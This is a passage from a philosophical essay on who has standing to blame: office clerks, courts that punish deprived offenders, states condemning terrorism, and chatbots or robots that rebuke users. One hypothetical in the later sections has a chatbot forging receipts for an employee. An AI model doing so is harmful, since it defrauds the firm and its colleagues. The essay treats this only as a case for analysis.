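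Her reply also softens her view. Earlier she says that address *will* misfire if the dominant party doesn't recognise the speaker's standing, but here she says only that it is less likely to succeed. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since people sometimes realise they have underestimated someone only while she is reproaching them.

Some theories of language give hearers more power than this. In *Your word against mine* (2020), McDonald describes a theory on which the speaker's intention determines which act she might perform, and the hearer can only make it succeed or fail. But in *Reimagining Illocutionary Force* (2021), McDonald defends the view that speaker and hearer settle an utterance's force by agreement. On that view, Ana might be able to keep the clerk's words from becoming a rebuke. She still couldn't make the complaint unjustified, because what she did to the travel budget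 doesn't depend on how they classify the conversation.

Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, suggests that silence may consist in lacking a power to perform a speech act. She takes this sense of "power" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it for what rules enable people to do, such as make a valid will. The clerk may lose such a power if the office's habits leave her with no effective way to call anyone to account. But she can be entitled to an answer even if she has no means of getting one, just as a creditor is still owed his money if no court will hear him.

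Carbonell also considers collective protest, which sometimes gets around the problem. The authorities arrested Zimmerman, for example, only after large public protests. But she points out that someone whose standing others respect doesn't need thousands of supporters to get an answer. Violence occasionally conveys what words could not, but a prison riot over a real injustice may only convince outsiders that the prisoners don't deserve a hearing.

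### Reproaching people who have an excuse

Suppose the senior staff have always talked over the clerks and laughed at their complaints. Nobody has ever questioned it, and Ana has had little reason to think it wrong, so she may have an excuse. In *Responsibility and reproach* (1989), the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun argues that it can still be reasonable to reproach someone like her.

Calhoun discusses the oppressive practices that feminists criticise. When a whole society accepts such a practice, its members may not realise it is wrong, and she thinks they are then not to blame for taking part. But if nobody ever reproached them, nobody would learn that the practice was wrong. Reproach makes a moral standard public and conveys that people are obliged to meet it. A polite explanation might leave Ana thinking that listening to clerks is an optional kindness.

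It may seem unfair to reproach Ana for something she isn't to blame for so that the office can learn from it. The unfairness is small if the reproach is mild, and once she understands it she will no longer have an excuse. Publicly humiliating her to educate everyone else would be much harder to justify.

Calhoun sets aside the requirement that the person being reproached be blameworthy. This doesn't show that the critic needs no standing, although Calhoun's reasoning might extend that far. A senior colleague who laughed at clerks until last month could help publicise the new standard, particularly if he admitted his own part. If he still laughed at them, he would undermine the message that the standard binds everyone.

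Her argument also raises a difficulty that Carbonell's cases illustrate. Reproach can teach people only if somebody listens, and the people a practice harms are often the ones others are least willing to listen to. But the person who listens doesn't always have to be the one reproached. Ana may dismiss the clerk's complaint while the trainee at the next desk takes it seriously.

### "Who are you to talk?" as a way of silencing critics

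People who have no good answer to a complaint can challenge the critic's standing instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this retort may simply be an evasion. *Rejecting and challenging illocutionary acts* examines how hearers contest speech acts that they think the speaker is not entitled to perform. If prejudice shapes that belief, a hearer can sincerely think he is enforcing a fair rule.

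Each of the usual conditions can be abused in this way. A violent husband can tell the neighbours that his marriage is none of their business. Someone who profits from a bad practice can tell its victims that they went along with it for years. Lia Lee's father tried to blame the hospital staff, but they already thought of him as a parent who disobeyed doctors. That supposed record was enough to make him the one at fault again, without anyone having to say "Who are you to talk?"

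Ghezae and colleagues' results suggested that people assume a blamer has standing until his conduct indicates otherwise. Prejudice may deny some critics this benefit of the doubt. It can also lead people to search one critic's past more thoroughly than another's. Suppose the clerk once took home a box of the firm's pens, and Ana brings this up although the manager has taken several boxes. The pens may be slightly relevant, but Ana is using them selectively. It would also be suspicious if she found a reason to dismiss every critic, since a fair challenge to one person's standing leaves her answerable to others.

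These abuses partly support Dover's doubts about standing. But abandoning the idea of standing would do little for the clerk, because her colleagues dismiss her without mentioning her record. It would also deprive less powerful people of a useful reply. Langton observes that people can counter harmful speech by contradicting it or by undermining the power that makes it harmful. When a manager who ordered the padding lectures the staff about honesty, they can hardly contradict her, but they can refuse to let her speak as their judge.

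### Recognition or entitlement?

Someone who thinks that standing exists only where a community grants it can still say that the clerk suffers an injustice. Carbonell compares marginalised people to second-class citizens. Before women could vote, they objected that they lacked a legal right, not that officials ignored one they had. Perhaps the clerk likewise lacks standing, and her colleagues ought to give it to her.

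However, the comparison with the vote counts against this view. Women demanded the vote before they had it, so their standing to demand it could not have come from the vote. If standing depended wholly on recognition, people whom a community refused to recognise could not object to that refusal with any standing, and a recognised member would have to object for them. It is much more plausible that they can object themselves. If the clerk does not need her colleagues' permission to call them to account for ignoring her, it is hard to see why she would need it to call Ana to account for taking the money.

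Some kinds of standing do depend on what a community grants. The clerk can't dock Ana's pay unless the firm gives her that job, and she won't become the person everyone consults about ethics until they trust her. Her standing to blame Ana doesn't depend on being given a job or being trusted. She has it because she can understand and make moral demands, the money was partly hers to use, and she has done nothing to forfeit that standing. Her colleagues control whether she gets an answer, but they wrong her again by laughing.

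## Do states and other institutions have standing to condemn?

Even if Ana's colleagues won't take up the clerk's complaint, her firm could discipline her or report her to the police, and a court might then convict her of fraud. But few people think we owe a firm or a court consideration for its own sake. If the firm closed, we might feel sorry for its staff and customers, but not for the firm. Institutions are therefore a good test of whether a critic needs moral status to have standing.

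### Can a court blame anyone?

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group is an agent if it has aims, forms a view of its circumstances and acts on that view to pursue its aims. A company or a court does this, unlike a queue at a bus stop. To answer the objection that the aims and views really belong to the members, they use cases like the following, in which the firm sues Ana for the cost of a dinner and three judges have to decide whether she owes it.

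| | Did the rules forbid the claim? | Did Ana file it? | Must she repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, although each judge's are consistent, so the court needs a procedure for resolving this. If it follows the majority on the first two questions, it will order Ana to repay even though two of the three judges think she owes nothing. So the court's judgment can differ from what most of its members think.

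Such an agent might still be unable to blame anyone. Wallace thinks blame requires emotion, which a court presumably lacks. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Angela Smith's view that blame is a form of protest and need not involve any particular emotion. A court can protest against a fraud by convicting the person who committed it.

### Duff on the criminal trial

Antony Duff regards a conviction as a formal version of blame. In *Penal Coercion and the Apology Ritual*, he says that the citizens of a liberal state share a limited project of living together, and that wrongs that violate the project's defining values are every citizen's business. A trial calls the accused to answer a charge of public wrongdoing and, if the prosecution proves it, to answer for the wrong. Unless he can justify or excuse it, the court convicts him, which censures him as well as recording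 what he did.

Like Strawson, Duff thinks that calling an offender to account treats him as a member of the community. It also recognises that he wronged the victim, which a payment for the damage might not. Duff thinks punishment should continue this exchange, preferably through something like community service, which can convey how serious the wrong was and let the offender make amends. He concedes that imposing a burden on someone cannot by itself make him apologise, so a forced sentence is at most an attempt to persuade him.

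On Duff's account, the state wants thieves to feel remorse, so it needs the standing to ask for it. A state that only wanted to reduce theft would not need this standing, because it could treat thieves as a hazard to be managed. Duus-Otterström and Kelly (2019), in *Injustice and the right to punish*, point out that injustice can undermine the state's standing, which is a problem for any theory of punishment that relies on the state's moral authority.

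Ray (2025), in *In Their Name*, quotes Duff's view that offenders answer to "those, or that, in whose name this court speaks" rather than to the court itself. The court's standing would then come from the citizens, who do have moral status. Chau (2012), in *Duff on the Legitimacy of Punishment of Socially Deprived Offenders*, finds it "wholly mysterious" why a wrongdoer should owe an account to a collective, over and above the people in it.

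That conclusion may be hasty, since people owe money to firms every day. Ana doesn't owe her debt to any particular shareholder, and perhaps she can owe the firm an explanation in the same way. But if nobody connected with the firm had any interest in hearing it, it is hard to see why she would be wrong to keep quiet. So a critic may not need moral status of its own, as long as it acts for beings who have it.

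### A robbery in a neglected district

Chau sets out Duff's argument about deprived offenders in steps:

1. A court can legitimately punish an offender only if it has the standing to blame him.
2. The court acts in the name of the whole political community, so it has this standing only if the community does.
3. The community has treated deprived offenders unjustly and has lost its standing to blame them, though not its standing to blame other offenders.
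4. So punishing deprived offenders is illegitimate in a way that punishing others is not.

Watson's *A Moral Predicament in the Criminal Law* similarly argues that a society complicit in marginalised people's crimes has compromised its standing to condemn them. The legal philosopher Gustavo Beade (2019) argues that a state partly responsible for an offender's deprivation may have lost its standing to blame him.

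Suppose successive governments neglected the district where Joe grew up. They closed its secondary school, left his family in a damp flat for years, and ignored reports that boys there were drifting into robbery. At twenty, Joe robs Mrs Shah, who runs the corner shop, and breaks her wrist. He wasn't hungry, he knew it was wrong, and he could have walked past, so his upbringing doesn't excuse him. He asks the court, "Who are you to judge me?"

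Vogt lists three grounds for this challenge, which are hypocrisy, complicity and the offender's earlier exclusion from full membership in the community. The charge of hypocrisy would be strong if the police regularly stole cash from people they searched, but a wealthy robber could make the same charge. Yost (2024) objects that arguments from standing would also prevent states from blaming advantaged offenders, and concludes that a lack of standing is not what troubles us about punishing the disadvantaged. This seems right about hypocrisy, because the police thefts would make the state's condemnation just as hypocritical whoever was on trial.

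Complicity fits Joe's case better, since the governments knew that neglect was making robbery more likely and had a duty to act. Unlike Ana's manager, who told her to pad her claims, they didn't tell Joe to rob anyone, but he can still fairly complain if the court describes the robbery as his doing alone. He would have a weaker complaint if he had beaten up his girlfriend, unless the neglect had contributed to that as well. According to Chau, most of Duff's critics similarly argue that a community with an unjust distribution of goods can keep its right to blame deprived offenders for some kinds of crime.

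Joe's exclusion would undermine the state's standing to condemn any of his crimes. Duff holds that calling people to account is reciprocal, so a community that hasn't treated Joe as a citizen can't demand that he answer as one. This explains why Joe has a complaint that the wealthy robber lacks. But Joe can't make that complaint to Mrs Shah, who lives in the same streets and had no more say over the school than he did.

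Her position makes this a predicament for Watson, who thinks the criminal law keeps its right and duty to protect people from serious crime. If the court let Joe go, the state would fail Mrs Shah as well. Neither Duff nor Watson recommends this in practice. They propose measures such as lighter sentences, different prosecution policies and social reform, and Duff adds a ritual in which offenders could describe the injustice they have experienced. The judge might begin by admitting what the governments did to Joe's district, much as the repentant manager should admit her part before she confronts Ana. Joe would have little reason to take the admission seriously if the school stayed shut.

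### Authority without blame

In *Why standing to blame may be lost but authority to hold accountable retained*, Lacey and Pickard (2021) think that moral and legal philosophers have borrowed too much from each other, describing personal relationships as if they were trials and then trials as if they were personal relationships.

Lacey and Pickard imagine a boy whose parent leaves him in charge of his younger sister and tells him to send her to her room if she misbehaves. He winds her up until she starts throwing things, and then sends her to her room. If he then taunted her about it, she could fairly answer "You made me do it!" But he keeps the authority to send her to her room, and the parent would be even angrier if he let her wreck the house because he thought he had lost his standing. Similarly, a therapist who misuses drugs can challenge a client about his drug use, although she would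 be a hypocrite if she condemned him for it.

They think criminal law is more like these relationships than like one person blaming another. Its purpose is to regulate conduct and reduce harm, so it has no standing to blame, and so none to lose. The court can find that Joe broke the law without excuse, which they call "detached" blame, and hold him to account. It should avoid "affective" blame, which involves hostile emotions and condemnation of his character. They draw on clinical work in which patients have to take responsibility for their behaviour to change it, but tend to withdraw from treatment if staff blame them. For this reason Gardner, in *Why Blame?*, calls them "efficacy sceptics" about blame.

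This is a good answer to the worry that nobody could stop Joe. But the boy has authority only to send his sister upstairs, and by the same reasoning the court wouldn't have authority to tell Joe he is a disgrace. Many judges do say such things. Lacey and Pickard are partly describing what criminal law ought to be, and until courts become like that, Joe's challenge still applies to the condemnation. Kelly agrees that criminal law should not be an instrument of moral blame, but she also accepts that injustice undermines officials' standing to blame.

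Mendlow considers a reform that would separate the two tasks by confining moral blame to the court's decision on guilt and treating the sanction as a clinical exercise in reducing crime. Joe could then dispute the court's standing to censure him without disputing its power to keep him away from Mrs Shah. She may want someone to tell him that he wronged her, but she can do that herself if the court gives her the chance.

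Lacey and Pickard allow that a state can lose its authority to hold people to account if it is so undemocratic and unequal that it is illegitimate. But this judgement is about the whole state, so if the state is legitimate, what it did to Joe's district may be a reason for a lighter sentence but doesn't reduce its authority over him. Legitimacy also can't be entirely separated from blame while courts still condemn people. *The Authority of Moral Oversight* argues that a state that censures wrongdoing makes ambitious claims to authority, and that its legitimacy depends on whether it can justify them.

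### What can an office supply?

The boy could send his sister upstairs because a parent had put him in charge. Ray asks whether an office can also supply the standing to demand amends. In Ray's example, a man called Rowdy holds a wild party, and his guests trespass on a neighbour's land and damage her fence. The community's elected Spokesperson suspends some of his privileges and demands that he make amends. The Spokesperson has little regard for the rules herself, and she encouraged him to hold the party and lent him the sound system. Ray thinks that she couldn't hold Rowdy to account on her own behalf, but that "You're just as bad as me!" is no answer when she acts for the community. She may be unfit for the job, but Rowdy still has to answer to his neighbours.

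The same seems true of Ana's manager. If the firm gives her the job of recovering money paid on false claims, Ana can't keep the money on the grounds that the manager told her to pad her claims. The manager can also read out a reprimand that the firm has approved. But if she adds that she is personally disappointed, Ana can dismiss this, because holding an office can entitle someone to deliver another party's blame without making her own indignation any less hypocritical.

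For Ray, this is a problem for those who say that an unjust state has lost its standing. If the state acts for its people as Spokesperson acts for hers, its own hypocrisy and complicity aren't enough to disqualify it. They would have to show that the people have lost their standing too. Ray considers two ways of doing this:

- **The citizens have lost it as a collective.** Ray thinks this faces metaphysical difficulties. A few million citizens certainly have no obvious way of forming a joint view except through the state, so it is unclear that they are an agent in List and Pettit's sense.
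- **Most citizens have lost it individually.** Ray replies that most of them still have standing over serious crimes such as assault and murder. At most, the state would lose its standing over minor offences. It could then condemn Joe for breaking Mrs Shah's wrist, but perhaps not for stealing a sandwich.

Chau suggests that courts could act on behalf of only the just citizens, those who haven't wronged deprived offenders. If you promised both your parents that you would go to university and your father released you, your sister could still hold you to the promise on your mother's behalf. Likewise, a court could tell Joe that he still owes an account to the citizens who never wronged him. Joe might ask who they are. Mrs Shah is probably one of them, but it is harder to say whether someone who voted for lower taxes counts if closing the school helped to pay for the tax cut.

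That voter also poses a problem for Ray's comparison. Spokesperson lent out her sound system as a private person, whereas the governments that closed the school claimed to act for the public. Ray holds that a state acts in its citizens' name only if it reasonably interprets what their rights and duties require, so the citizens could deny that the school was closed in their name while accepting that the conviction was. Joe may think this is too convenient for them. Even if her office can protect a critic from objections to her own record, she remains open to objections to the people she represents.

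### Cohen on condemning terrorism

A state that condemns foreigners usually can't claim to be regulating them, because its laws apply mainly within its own territory. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* begins with a 2003 radio interview in which Zvi Shtauber, Israel's ambassador to the United Kingdom, accepted that Palestinians had some legitimate grievances but said that "nothing can justify the deliberate targeting of innocent civilians". Cohen asks whether Israel's representative was in a position to say this, even if it is true.

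Cohen considers two retorts Palestinians might make when an Israeli official condemns terrorism. They might charge Israel with hypocrisy, saying that it has killed many civilians itself, or with complicity, saying that it caused their grievance and left them without effective peaceful ways to pursue it. Both charges depend on disputed facts, and neither shows that terrorism is justified. The official could answer the charge of hypocrisy by saying that Israel doesn't aim at civilians, even when it foresees that some will die. Whether that makes the wrongs different enough is itself a moral dispute. An organisation that bombs buses is also open to the charge of hypocrisy if it condemns others for killing civilians.

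*Casting the first stone* (2023), a reply that shares Cohen's main title, asks whether Cohen himself had standing to criticize Israel. Like Todd, it ties standing to commitment. It argues that Cohen had no standing because anger motivated his criticism, and that Israel could therefore disregard it. This seems too strict if any anger is enough to remove standing, because anger at a wrong is often a sign of commitment. Even if Cohen lacked standing, that would not settle whether the ambassador had it, since somebody less angry could make Cohen's argument.

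The retorts concern the state the ambassador represents, so they would apply even if his own record were spotless. Ray's argument might still help him, because his government's conduct would not be enough to silence him if he spoke only in the name of Israelis whose relatives had died in the bombings. But an ambassador normally speaks for his government as well, and listeners may take his condemnation as a defence of its policies. A mother whose son died on a bus can condemn the bombers herself without defending any policy.

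## Can a machine have standing to rebuke a person?

When a machine reproaches someone, it is harder to say whose reproach it is than when an ambassador speaks for a government or a bereaved mother speaks for herself. Suppose Ana's firm gives its staff a chatbot to help with paperwork, and she asks it for receipts for two taxi rides she never took. It replies, "That would be stealing from the people who share your budget. You should be ashamed of asking." Ana asks what right it has to criticize her.

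The three usual conditions on standing give her retort little support. The chatbot has never padded an expense claim, though that means very little because it has no expenses to claim. It also had no part in her earlier claims. She could tell an eavesdropping stranger to mind his own business, but she asked the chatbot for help, which made this its business, if a chatbot can have any. Her retort makes more sense as a doubt about whether a chatbot can call anyone to account at all.

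### Why might a robot rebuke people?

Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, argue that a morally competent robot must be willing to rebuke people who propose doing something wrong, even if this is impolite. They begin with the danger of saying nothing. In earlier experiments by two of them, participants read about or watched a person telling a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room with two, and the robot asked only which one. Afterwards, participants were more inclined to think that the robot saw nothing wrong with destroying a computer, and to see nothing wrong with it themselves. A chatbot that asked Ana which dates she wanted on the receipts might likewise make forging them seem more normal.

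That is a good reason for the chatbot not to play along, but a plain refusal would also avoid the problem. Zhu and colleagues defend blame in particular by appealing to Confucian role ethics, which holds that people's duties depend on their roles in relation to others. In this tradition, friendship is one of the five cardinal relationships, and someone who sees a friend going wrong ought to say so instead of flattering him. Zhu and colleagues think a robot that works closely with someone for a long time, such as one that cares for a child or an elderly person, could take on a similar role.

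The rebuke is meant to work through shame. The Confucian philosopher Mencius held that people have an innate "heart of shame", which can grow into the virtue of righteousness. On this view, someone who blushes at a rebuke may start to ask what kind of person she is becoming, and in time may learn to blame herself without prompting. Timing matters because a selfish desire may recede if someone objects to it at once, and Confucius advised against censuring what is already past. The chatbot's objection, which comes before Ana has forged anything, is therefore better timed than that of the honest colleague who finds out a month later. Zhu and colleagues add that a friend should blame only if it is likely to make the other person reflect.

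All this gives designers a reason to build robots that rebuke people, but the reason is the good the rebukes would do, not any standing the robots have. A photograph of Ana filling in the form might also make her ashamed, and nobody would ask whether the photograph had standing. The appeal to friendship is more relevant, because friends do have standing to reproach one another. But a friend who reproaches Ana also has to listen when she reproaches them. Zhu and colleagues allow that robots may help people reflect on themselves even if the robots cannot reflect on themselves, and such a robot would never be reproached in return. Ray's argument about offices suggested that a firm can appoint someone to deliver its reprimands, but an appointment can't give a robot the standing of a friend.

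### Being ashamed in front of a robot

In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, Elder is sympathetic to Zhu and colleagues' Confucian proposal but finds evidence that seems to count against it. Students revise their drafts more thoroughly if they think the comments come from a program, because they tend to take a teacher's criticism as a personal attack. People learning a language seem more willing to make mistakes in front of a robot tutor. Some elderly people prefer a robot's help with bathing because they find it less embarrassing. In each case the machine seems to help because nobody is judging, but the proposal requires the person to feel judged.

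One could reply that shame works differently in moral learning, since none of these people had done anything morally wrong. Elder considers this reply ad hoc without an explanation of the difference, and offers another explanation by comparing robots to cartoons. People accept an emoji's smile as it appears, but they search a real face for hidden motives. A student who reads dislike into everything his teacher writes may be able to accept the same correction from a robot. Mature shame in the Confucian tradition also involves imagining how an exemplary person would see one's conduct, rather than fearing whoever is watching, and a simple, impersonal robot might stand in for that imagined judge. Elder borrows from the scholar Michael Puett the idea of an "as-if" space, where people can practise being corrected without the resentments of a real relationship.

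Elder acknowledges that this is speculative, but researchers could test it, for example by comparing rebukes from a familiar robot with rebukes from one the person has just met. If Elder is right, though, an as-if rebuke is useful partly because nobody is really rebuking the person. Suppose Ana blushes because the chatbot's message makes her picture the honest colleague reading her request. She is then responding to the colleague's authority, or to her own.

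### What did the robot experiments measure?

The best-documented experiments date from around 2021, before chatbots were widely used, and the robots in them were drawings or short videos with scripted lines. We can infer little from them about how people would react to a current language model, but they separate some things that are easy to confuse.

For *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) recruited 555 people online. Each read an illustrated story about a repairman in a coal mine who sees a runaway train carrying four miners toward a wall. He can divert it onto a side track, which would save the four but kill a miner working there. He asks his assistant, a human in some versions and a robot in others, whether to divert the train, and the assistant advises for or against it. Participants then rated the assistant.

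| Average rating | Human assistant | Robot assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for advising him to divert the train (0–10) | 3.30 | 4.16 |
| Blame for advising him not to (0–10) | 3.39 | 5.26 |
| Moral trust, that is, how ethical and sincere the assistant seemed (0–7) | 4.55 | 3.66 |

Participants blamed the robot more overall, though the evidence for a difference was strong only when the assistant advised against diverting the train. They also trusted the robot less morally, but there was no overall difference in "capacity trust", which measured how reliable and capable the assistant seemed. Their negative judgments of the robot were therefore not simply due to expecting it to get things wrong. These results don't show whether a robot has standing to rebuke a person, because someone can doubt a colleague's sincerity and still owe him an answer.

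The blame ratings also come from a selected group. The researchers excluded 38.9 per cent of the 370 people who read about a robot, because in their comments they rejected the idea that a robot could be a proper target of blame. The rest had accepted, at least for the sake of the exercise, that a robot can be at fault.

Other experiments examined whether a robot's moral language changes what people do. *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 316 online workers across four experiments. The workers counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in a passage from an 1847 book, watched a video of a small humanoid robot, and then repeated the task with a second passage. The robot told some workers that they were obliged to provide good data if they accepted payment, and described to others what a good paid research participant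 does. A third group heard neither reminder. The description of a good participant improved accuracy in only one of the four experiments, the one in which people filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes before starting the second passage.

Perhaps the questionnaire had made them think about what the robot said. In *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*, Wen, Kim and colleagues tested this by giving 119 people one of the two reminders and asking half of them to write about it for at least six minutes. Those who wrote made an average of 3.6 fewer errors in the second task than in the first, while the others made 0.2 fewer. The wording of the reminder made no clear difference. But everyone heard the robot, so we can't tell how much its words contributed. Writing about careful work for six minutes might have helped as much if the reminder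 had been a printed notice.

Neither study compared the robot with a human speaker, and the workers hadn't done anything wrong, so they received a reminder rather than a rebuke. Larger effects would not settle whether a robot has standing either, because a speed camera also makes people drive more slowly, and drivers don't owe it an explanation.

### Does moral authority need a life behind the words?

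Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that machines can't have moral authority however good their answers are. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give. He follows the advice and sleeps soundly.

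Most readers will think Adam has missed something, although we would not say this of a man who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments or follows an engineer's advice about his car. If the engineer is wrong, the car's owner can say he made the best choice he could with the information he had. Adam can't console himself this way, because the decision was his and any remorse will be about what *he* did.

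Sparrow thinks the source of moral advice matters for a related reason. Two people can use the same words about grief or betrayal when only one of them has something to say. This depends on how they have lived and whether they "stand behind" what they say, knowing that others may hold them responsible for it. A remark can therefore be profound when an admirable person makes it but banal when printed on a tea towel. Sparrow concludes that a machine can advise us only as a book can, because it has no life that could show it understands what is at stake, and no face or voice that could show whether it is serious.

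He says explicitly that this has nothing to do with reliability. He even denies that we can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is, which seems too strong, since we learn that some friends give bad advice. But his main point doesn't depend on that claim, because Adam's reliance on his app looks shallow even though the app gives excellent advice by its designers' standards.

*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) replies with a variation on the story. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is in despair, has little time, and has thought of flipping a coin. Nobody else knows him well enough to help. Hal offers its view of what he should do in light of his own values and his father's, and Adam accepts it, knowing that he remains responsible. Gogoshin doubts that we would criticise him for this, and that seems right.

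Gogoshin also asks whether an adviser needs "moral standing", which here means that the listener respects the adviser's values and way of life. A person might read a message on a tea towel and decide to take it seriously without knowing anything about who put it there.

This reply works for advice, because nobody needs standing to blame in order to advise. It doesn't justify a machine's demand for Ana's remorse, since even the words on a tea towel can make her think without giving the towel any standing to demand an answer. Hal's advantage is also limited to what it knows about the person it advises. If Hal had studied Ana for years, it might correctly predict that she was about to pad another claim. It could then point out that padding conflicts with things she says she values, and she might reproach herself, but Hal would not be the one reproaching her.

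Sparrow's argument only partly applies to rebuke. The authority he describes is closer to that of a person whom others consult about ethics, and nobody needs that authority to complain about a theft. The honest colleague may be young and dull, with nothing wise to say, but Ana still has to answer him. Sparrow's point about responsibility for one's words does apply. If the honest colleague calls Ana a thief by mistake, he has wronged her, and she can expect him to be sorry. If the chatbot makes the same mistake, she can complain to the firm, but on Sparrow's view it makes no sense to suppose that the chatbot might feel remorse, so it risks nothing by accusing her.

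### Can a machine vouch for anything?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, extend this thought from rebukes and advice to ordinary statements. If they are right, the chatbot can't even tell Ana that her claim is false, at least not in the way a colleague can. They rely on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to do something. The speaker takes on a commitment to defend the claim with reasons, and to accept what follows from it.
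2. Only a being that others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its outputs.
4. So machines don't assert anything, and their outputs aren't testimony.
5. So a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if some human being takes responsibility for it.

Brandom illustrates the difference with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we might from a light sensor. But the parrot hasn't committed itself to anything, such as the claim that the object isn't green. Someone who has watched it for weeks and says "If the parrot squawks, there's something red" has to answer for that claim.

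Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook the gap because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it. Suppose the firm's software marks one of Ana's claims as false. An accountant who has checked the software's past results can vouch for it, and others may then rely on her word. If the accountant is wrong, "the machine said so" may excuse her, but it doesn't justify the accusation. The gap becomes serious when nobody can check the output, or when the firm blames an accountant for results she never agreed to vouch for.

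This argument concerns responsibility, so it applies even to a very accurate machine. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person may notice that a machine's outputs track the facts and form beliefs on that basis, but that person is then responsible for those beliefs. They think outputs that nobody vouches for are worthless as evidence. Either way, the machine itself never tells us anything. As Coates observed, someone who blames another person at least implies a claim about her, so a chatbot that can't make the claim can't make the accusation.

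The argument depends mostly on its third step. Sparrow and Flenady defend this step by arguing that remorse and punishment make sense only for beings with expressive faces and bodies, but they don't insist on that defence. They say it is enough if the reader agrees that machines can't be *full* moral agents. That may not be enough. The six-year-old who told her father "You promised" isn't a full moral agent, and we hold her only partly responsible for what she says, but she was certainly telling him something. If responsibility comes in degrees, the ability to assert things may too. The argument therefore needs the stronger premise that machines aren't responsible to any degree, which many people accept about present machines.

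### Would Ana demean herself by answering?

Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) go further, arguing in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that she ought not to answer the chatbot. They build on Darwall's idea that people who make demands of one another recognise each other's authority. They argue that today's chatbots lack the moral attitudes and understanding to do this, so a user who treats one as an equal grants it an authority that it can't grant her in return, and so lowers herself.

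They compare chatbots to Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula supposedly wanted to make consul. Having to seek the horse's advice would have humiliated the senators. Chatbots are more dangerous here, since nobody thinks a horse is returning their respect, while chatbots produce apologies, thanks and expressions of concern.

On this view, asking a chatbot for a weather forecast or a translation is not demeaning, because it presupposes nothing about the machine's moral attitudes. Complaining to one is different, because a person who complains usually wants a sincere acknowledgement that they were treated badly as well as a refund. Asking for life advice is different too. The machine may also moralise uninvited. When the three philosophers pressed Microsoft's Copilot for an offensive joke in 2024, its output included the remark that "it's important to consider the impact they can have".

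If this is right, Ana may dismiss the chatbot's demand that she feel ashamed, and she would fail to respect herself if she apologised to it. The objection is about standing, because even a chatbot that judged every expense claim correctly could not recognise her as someone with authority over it.

But a lack of reciprocity alone can't make an apology demeaning. A babysitter who apologises to a baby for pinching it gets no recognition back, but she doesn't lower herself. The difference seems to be that she wronged the baby, whereas Ana has done nothing to the chatbot. Ana would demean herself by accepting it as her judge. She could avoid this by treating the message as a reminder, or as one of Elder's as-if rebukes. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that some people use chatbots as a kind of make-believe, but doubt that even experienced users can keep this up, because the outputs sound so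 human. Keeping it up would be harder still for Ana, and she would be much more like one of Caligula's senators, if the firm made her apologise to the chatbot before it unlocked her expense account.

The argument is about current chatbots. If a later machine had second-personal competence, Ana would fail to respect *it* by refusing to listen.

### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

So the answer depends largely on whether a machine could be a moral agent. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a machine would have to be sentient to be one, meaning at least able to feel pleasure and pain. In the philosophy of mind, zombies are imaginary creatures that behave exactly as we do but have no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and insult people like anyone else, but without feeling sympathy or guilt.

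In Véliz's version of a familiar example, a machine is standing on a woman's foot, and the woman asks it to move because it is hurting her. The machine moves, but if it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave. Véliz thinks an algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, with numbers for their importance. In her view, a moral agent need not have felt every kind of pain, since a man can sympathise with a woman in labour, but it must have felt something.

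One objection is that a machine that behaves in every way like a moral agent is one. Véliz has two answers. The first is that designers can only give a machine stand-ins for moral reasons. A rule against making people cry would usually work, but it would wrongly forbid vaccinating a child who cries, and every exception the designers add is another rule that will fail somewhere. This is a worry about reliability, and it would weaken if machines handled unfamiliar cases better. Her second answer is that if we blame algorithms, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That would be a bad result, but it doesn't show that algorithms aren't agents. Firms answer for much of what their employees do, even though the employees are moral agents.

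Gogoshin requires less, suggesting that a machine might detect that something matters morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel remorse. If Hal can follow its own moral advice, which Gogoshin thinks may be easier for machines than for biological creatures, Gogoshin sees no obvious reason why machines like it couldn't be moral agents in the future. Gogoshin presents this as a reason to keep an open mind and doesn't claim that any existing machine is a moral agent.

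We can test the two views by supposing that the chatbot made false receipts for another employee on Monday, then rebuked Ana on Tuesday. Ana might naturally type, "You did it for him!" If she said this to a colleague who had done the same, she would be accusing him of hypocrisy, and he would have to explain himself or lose his standing. With the chatbot, most of us would suspect a fault and tell the firm to fix it. That reaction fits Véliz's view, since a being that can't be a hypocrite probably has no standing to lose.

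But a later machine might acknowledge the inconsistency, tell the accounts department about Monday's receipts, and refuse all such requests from then on, yet feel nothing. Whether it would then have held itself to the demand depends on what guilt is. If guilt is essentially a painful feeling, the machine lacks something that Darwall's theory requires. If blame is a kind of protest, as Angela Smith thinks, perhaps a machine can protest against both its own conduct and Ana's. Philosophers disagreed about guilt and blame long before anyone applied the question to machines, and building better machines won't settle it. Gogoshin's proposal at least suggests looking at whether the machine applies to itself what it demands of others, even when nobody is checking.

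### What can a machine do without standing?

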